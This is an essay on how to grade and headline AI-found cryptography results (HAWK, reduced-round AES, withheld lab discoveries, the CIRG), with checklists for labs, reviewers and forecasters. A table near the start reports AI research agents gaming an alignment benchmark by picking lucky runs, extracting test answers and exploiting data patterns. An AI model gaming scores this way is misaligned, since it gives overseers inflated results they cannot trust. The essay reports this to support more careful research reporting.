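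Both arguments are right about different parts of the practice. Alignment researchers should borrow the description in full, but not most of the grades. "Broken" still makes sense for a defence, since one clear failure under ordinary conditions is enough to justify it. No grade for success is equally clear, because a method that has passed every test so far may not have been tested hard enough. Researchers should report which tests such a method passed and leave out the grade.

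### A table for reporting alignment results

This version adapts the cryptographers' table and fills it in for the weak-to-strong study.

| Entry | Weak-to-strong study |
|---|---|
| Full problem | People reliably supervise models more capable than themselves |
| Weakened variant | A model with 0.5 billion parameters supervises one with four billion |
| Task | Judge which of two chatbot replies is better |
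| Meaning of the score | 0 is the teacher's level, 1 is the student's level after training on correct labels |
| Best earlier result | 0.23, from published methods that two people tuned for seven days |
| New result | 0.97 |
| Access to the score during the search | Unlimited |
| Known cheating | Picking lucky runs, extracting test answers, exploiting patterns in the data |
| Other tasks | Best method worked on mathematics and code, second method failed on code |
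| Nearest test to the full problem | A different method, which had scored 0.78, gained half a point on Claude Sonnet 4, within the noise |
| Further training afterwards | None reported |
| Checking | By the researchers, with code released for others |

The row for the attacker's powers becomes a row for access to the score. An agent that can request its score thousands of times has an advantage similar to that of an attacker who can have any text encrypted, and readers need to know about it for the same reason. Limiting the number of requests is not an easy fix, because Wen and colleagues found that a cap stopped the cheating only when it was as low as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

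In the row for other tasks, the table should also give the source of the new questions, because a new test is useful only if it does not share the old one's flaws. Some of the agents' tricks on mathematics and code exploited patterns in the data, and they also worked on the harder questions set aside to catch them, because those questions had the same patterns. For this study, the most useful next entry would be the 0.97 method's result on a production model, measured again after the rest of that model's training.

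## Wording the claim so that the grade survives publication

Few people will read a description with a dozen entries. Most see only a title, a headline or a quoted sentence, so those few words have to convey what the target was, whether anyone uses it, and whether anyone could carry out the attack.

### Habits that restrain exaggeration

Cryptographers usually put the variant in the title. The paper on Claude's AES attack has "7-Round AES" in its title, and the 2013 paper it improves on has "Reduced-Round AES" and "Single-Key Setting", so a specialist knows that the attack falls short of the full cipher and does not need related keys. Authors who reach an unweakened target put "full" in the title, as in the paper on the first collision for full SHA-1. A journalist who copied these titles would get the grade roughly right.

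Cryptographers also often send an attack to a scheme's designers before publishing it. Designers know the scheme best and have a strong motive to find a mistake in the attack. Anthropic gave HAWK's designers several weeks. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic later thanked them for helping verify the result, but did not say whether they had checked the proof, run the code or both. The designers confirmed the main claim and withdrew their scheme the day after the announcement. Their response is convincing because they had more to lose than anyone else by accepting the attack.

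Public challenges help because someone else sets the target before the attack exists. Anthropic's HAWK code accepts only keys of the challenge size, HAWK-256. It tests a recovered key by signing a message and checking the signature with NIST's reference software, so anyone can see what the attack achieves and at which size.

*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes a bounty that the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had offered three years earlier for explaining how the "seeds" behind NIST's standard elliptic curves were chosen. People had long wondered whether someone had picked these starting values to hide a weakness. In October 2026, a team from Anthropic showed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time of day. Valsorda, who judged the claim, checked the answer by rewriting the procedure himself.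 He also reported that the answer doesn't explain why the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published.

*AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, in the newsletter qtonicquantum, reports that within hours of the HAWK announcement, people on NIST's forum were arguing that AI-assisted attacks should come with machine-checkable proofs or working demonstrations on scaled-down targets. The rule seems reasonable, since AI models can produce plausible attacks much faster than experts can read them.

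### Where the habits fail

All of this works among people who share a vocabulary. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) repeats an unnamed source's report that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, "was broken". Alongside it, he reminds readers that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people, but anyone who quotes only the first sentence leaves the reminder out.

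Anthropic's July announcement was careful by the standards of the field. Its summary called the results "substantial research advances" and said that they did not currently affect any production systems. But two descriptions in it could still mislead a newcomer. The summary explains cryptographic algorithms as methods for keeping online data private, which does not describe HAWK, a signature scheme that nobody was using. It also calls the second target "round-reduced AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher". That is true of full AES but not of the seven-round version, so "a shortened version of AES that nobody uses" would have been harder to misread.

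Headline writers then had to fit two unlike results into one line. Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), calls them "very different in quality", and the headlines hid that difference in several ways:

- As already mentioned, a Russian headline announced an accidental crack, and Constantin's headline left out the word "reduced".
- OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in a public log of AI incidents, mentions reduced AES only in its AI-generated summary. That summary also refers to post-quantum "candidates", although HAWK was the only one.
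- eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* kept the variant in the headline, which shows that there was room for it.

Wording can also make a result sound smaller. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) calls HAWK "experimental". The term is accurate, but it doesn't convey that many people saw HAWK as a successor to Falcon, a signature scheme NIST had already chosen (*On AI & Cryptanalysis*, 2026). The word "helps" also understates the model's part, since Anthropic reports that the model did most of the research itself.

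### Rewriting a headline

Constantin's headline reads "Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms that years of expert review missed". It overstates the AES result, because the attack reveals no flaw in the full cipher that would make it easier to break. It also undersells the HAWK result by giving it equal billing with a faster version of an impossible attack. A more accurate headline of the same length would be:

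> Claude finds serious weakness in proposed HAWK signatures and faster attack on shortened AES

"Proposed" and "shortened" convey most of the claim's limits, and neither is a technical term. The rewrite omits the years of expert review, which are the best evidence about the model's ability. That could go in the line underneath: "Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Neither result affects systems in use."

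A day later, an editor could have dropped AES and written "Designers withdraw HAWK signature scheme after Claude finds weakness". This is true, and it is shorter and more dramatic than the original. An accurate story can still be interesting, though it may have to lead with just one result.

### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

Journalists and officials often need a grade before any journal can review a result. In late November 2026, 21 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to help with this. CIRG describes its purpose as reviewing advances in code-breaking and advising on how to disclose a break, tell those affected and plan for resilience. Its members include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, Nadia Heninger of UC San Diego and Inria, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research and Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan, all serving in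 a personal capacity.

CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks* reported the group's launch on 29 November, amid rumours that AI had broken widely used encryption. It found no established connection between the rumours and the launch.

CIRG published its first statement the next day, on Anthropic's lattice results, which the company had shared with several CIRG members two weeks earlier. The statement is a good model of graded wording. CIRG calls the attack impractical "at present", explains why the result matters anyway, and then tells organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, use the highest security level each application can support, and design systems so that they can replace one scheme quickly.

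The statement ends with a request that AI labs share what they tried, which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they spent on each. If a lab reports only "we found no attack," readers can't tell whether a scheme survived a serious attack or a brief look. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a scheme has a flaw of the kind AI models can find. If a model fails after a search that would find such a flaw half the time, the chance falls to about 11%. If the search would find it only one time in 20, the chance falls only to about 19%.

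The lattice work shows that a negative result can be useful. Anthropic tried and failed to find better attacks on lattice schemes without the extra algebraic structure, and new proofs strengthened the theory behind those schemes. CIRG treated these results together as meaningful evidence that the schemes are secure. But its statement gives no figure for the effort put into the failed attacks, so outsiders can't judge how much weight that failure deserves.

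Labs have some reason to hesitate, because a list of failed approaches could save an attacker time, and a short list of schemes that resisted attack would draw attention to the ones left off it. Labs could reduce both problems by reporting effort in broad bands and delaying entries for schemes they are still working on. CIRG cannot require any of this. It depends on labs' cooperation for early access, so outsiders should also want to know which members saw a result, for how long, and on what terms.

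### When the content is withheld

On 2 December, two days after CIRG's statement, the US government issued a warning that outsiders could not grade. The NSA, the White House cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. On the same day, the NSA, which protects the government's classified systems, separately told the operators of those systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

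People read these messages in opposite ways. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) lists three interpretations: everything is broken, everything is fine, and it depends. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, wrote that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) notes that Prince then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines, and that the Wall Street Journal ran a headline about fears of a "Bitcoin Doomsday".

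More cautious coverage still overstated the claim. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But it opens by saying the government believes AI is getting closer to cracking "the encryption that underpins all of modern life", although the agencies had written "some cryptography".

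On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the government had been referring to the weaknesses the two labs had found separately. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the announcement as part of a coordinated effort with the government to calm fears, after a week when Bitcoin's price plunged. The two labs also wrote that they were withholding their methods and exact discovery dates, and had restricted access to the findings.

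The description used for other attacks shows how little of the grade was public.

| Entry | What outsiders knew by 6 December |
|---|---|
| Full problem | Some cryptography in use, probably public-key, not named |
| Weakened variant | Undisclosed, including whether anyone ran an attack at any size |
| Attacker's powers | Undisclosed, including whether the attack needs a quantum computer |
| Goal | Undisclosed |
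| Best earlier result | Impossible to look up without knowing the target |
| New result | Undisclosed |
| Checking | Two labs found weaknesses separately, and a UK official called the discovery valid |

The last entry is fairly strong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. But the companies did not make clear whether they had found the same weakness, and if they had not, neither discovery confirms the other.

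The companies wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so outsiders could safely infer that a software patch will not remove them. The companies also wrote that the new post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. Schneier reasoned that moving to newer, less-studied algorithms would be an odd response to better AI code-breaking unless the trouble lay in the older ones.

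Identifying the algorithm is much harder. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) suspects 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256. The NSA told operators to look for algorithms outside its approved lists, which include RSA and the larger curve P-384 but not the smaller curves. Valsorda also suspected an attack by ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without progress in building quantum computers, and nobody had mentioned any such progress.

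Hurst (2026) is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*. The NSA had already specified P-384 and long RSA keys in earlier guidance, so it would probably have published the same list with or without a new attack. If so, the list is almost no evidence about which curves are weak. This objection seems right. The NSA also now allows combining an old curve with a post-quantum scheme, which Valsorda says goes against all its previous recommendations. That change is a better clue because it suggests haste, but it does not identify a target.

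Schneier's unnamed source is separate evidence for P-256, though only hearsay. It would be a mistake to count the source, Valsorda's analysis and the many posts repeating that analysis as several confirmations, because most of them go back to one paragraph of the NSA's guidance.

The severity is just as uncertain, partly because the official reassurances differ. The US agencies ruled out an "immediate and widespread" threat, but Valsorda points out that this is compatible with an attack only a few rich organisations could afford. The companies ruled out an immediate threat "to the public". Whitehouse's "no immediate threat" is the broadest of the three. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government had made clear whether the discoveries only weaken some mathematical assumptions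 or completely crack the affected standards.

The organisations' actions are also informative. Anthropic and OpenAI brought the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expensive change that suggests they take the weaknesses seriously. Britain's agency, by contrast, pointed organisations back to its existing timetable, under which the most important work should finish by January 2031. It probably would not have done that if it expected a practical break within months. Hurst adds that the US government may simply know how slow it is. Federal agencies had until December 2009 to adopt a security upgrade for internet addresses, and some of their domains still lack it.

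The December announcement should therefore be labeled "ungraded", because the public evidence fits anything on Aumasson's scale from "attacked" to a form of "broken" that requires heavy computation. A forecaster can give each possibility a probability, but should not average them into a single grade and report it as a finding.

The companies could probably have disclosed more. Their statement doesn't explain why it leaves out the names of the algorithms, though naming a target could tell attackers where to look. But Johnson describes how increasingly dire speculation filled the gap in information, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that panic will lead to a rushed migration that takes important systems offline. Soghoian also points out that NIST's statement of 3 December expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's reported research,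 which appears to mean the published lattice papers. Someone who thought the statement covered the secret findings would have been wrongly reassured.

As a compromise, outside experts could examine a withheld result in confidence and publish only a grade, such as "weaker than designed, no key recoverable today at any realistic cost". CIRG seems well suited to this, although its first statement covers only the lattice work. A grade from named experts would still give attackers a hint, but a much smaller one than the method would, and it would have answered the question most people were asking.

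### Dismissing a result because it concerns a variant

People who have learned to distrust headlines can make the opposite error and underrate a result. On 29 July, a reader could have concluded that the real HAWK scheme was fine because Anthropic had broken only its challenge size. But the announcement on NIST's forum already included the lower estimates for both full sizes, and the designers withdrew HAWK later that day. The words "challenge size" accurately described what Anthropic had run, but its argument also applied to the full sizes.

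A lab can prevent this by adding a sentence about how far the result extends. For HAWK, it might write, "We ran the attack only on the smallest size, but the proof covers every size." For AES, it would write, "The attack is faster on seven rounds and does not work on eight." Both results concern weakened variants, but only the HAWK result extends to the full problem.

The lattice result is harder to judge. Valsorda calls it completely theoretical and thinks it received too much attention. He also finds it reassuring, because it suggests that the labs have been studying the new standards and that this was the best attack they found. That assumes labs publish their best results, and three days later two of them announced that they were withholding some. They also said that the withheld weaknesses do not affect those standards, which supports his conclusion. CIRG is more cautious and expects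 the attack to improve soon. Its position seems better, since an attack that is harmless today can still be a good reason to avoid depending on a single kind of mathematics.

### Checklists

A lab's announcement should:

- Name the variant in the title and the first sentence, in words a newcomer understands.
- State whether anyone uses the target and whether users need to do anything.
- Put the new cost beside the best earlier one under the same rules, with dates.
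- Separate what the lab ran, what it proved and what it estimated.
- Explain whether the argument reaches the full problem and, if not, what stops it.
- List the other targets tried, those that resisted, and the effort spent on each.
- Describe what people contributed.
- If anything is secret, identify the missing entries, who has checked them, and when the lab expects to publish.

A reviewer's report should:

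- Restate the claim in the reviewer's own words and note any difference from the title.
- Specify which parts the reviewer ran, read or left unchecked.
- Test the attack on fresh instances that the lab did not supply, where this is possible.
- Confirm that the earlier result used for comparison was the best one available.
- Disclose the time spent, any use of AI in the checking, and any ties to the lab.

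A forecaster's note should:

- Define the event and the deadline precisely enough for someone else to score.
- Give the probability before and after the result.
- Record separate updates for the full problem and for AI capability.
- Trace each report to its origin, so that ten articles based on one source count once.
- For a withheld result, give an estimate for each plausible grade.
- Name the next result that would change the forecast, and by roughly how much.
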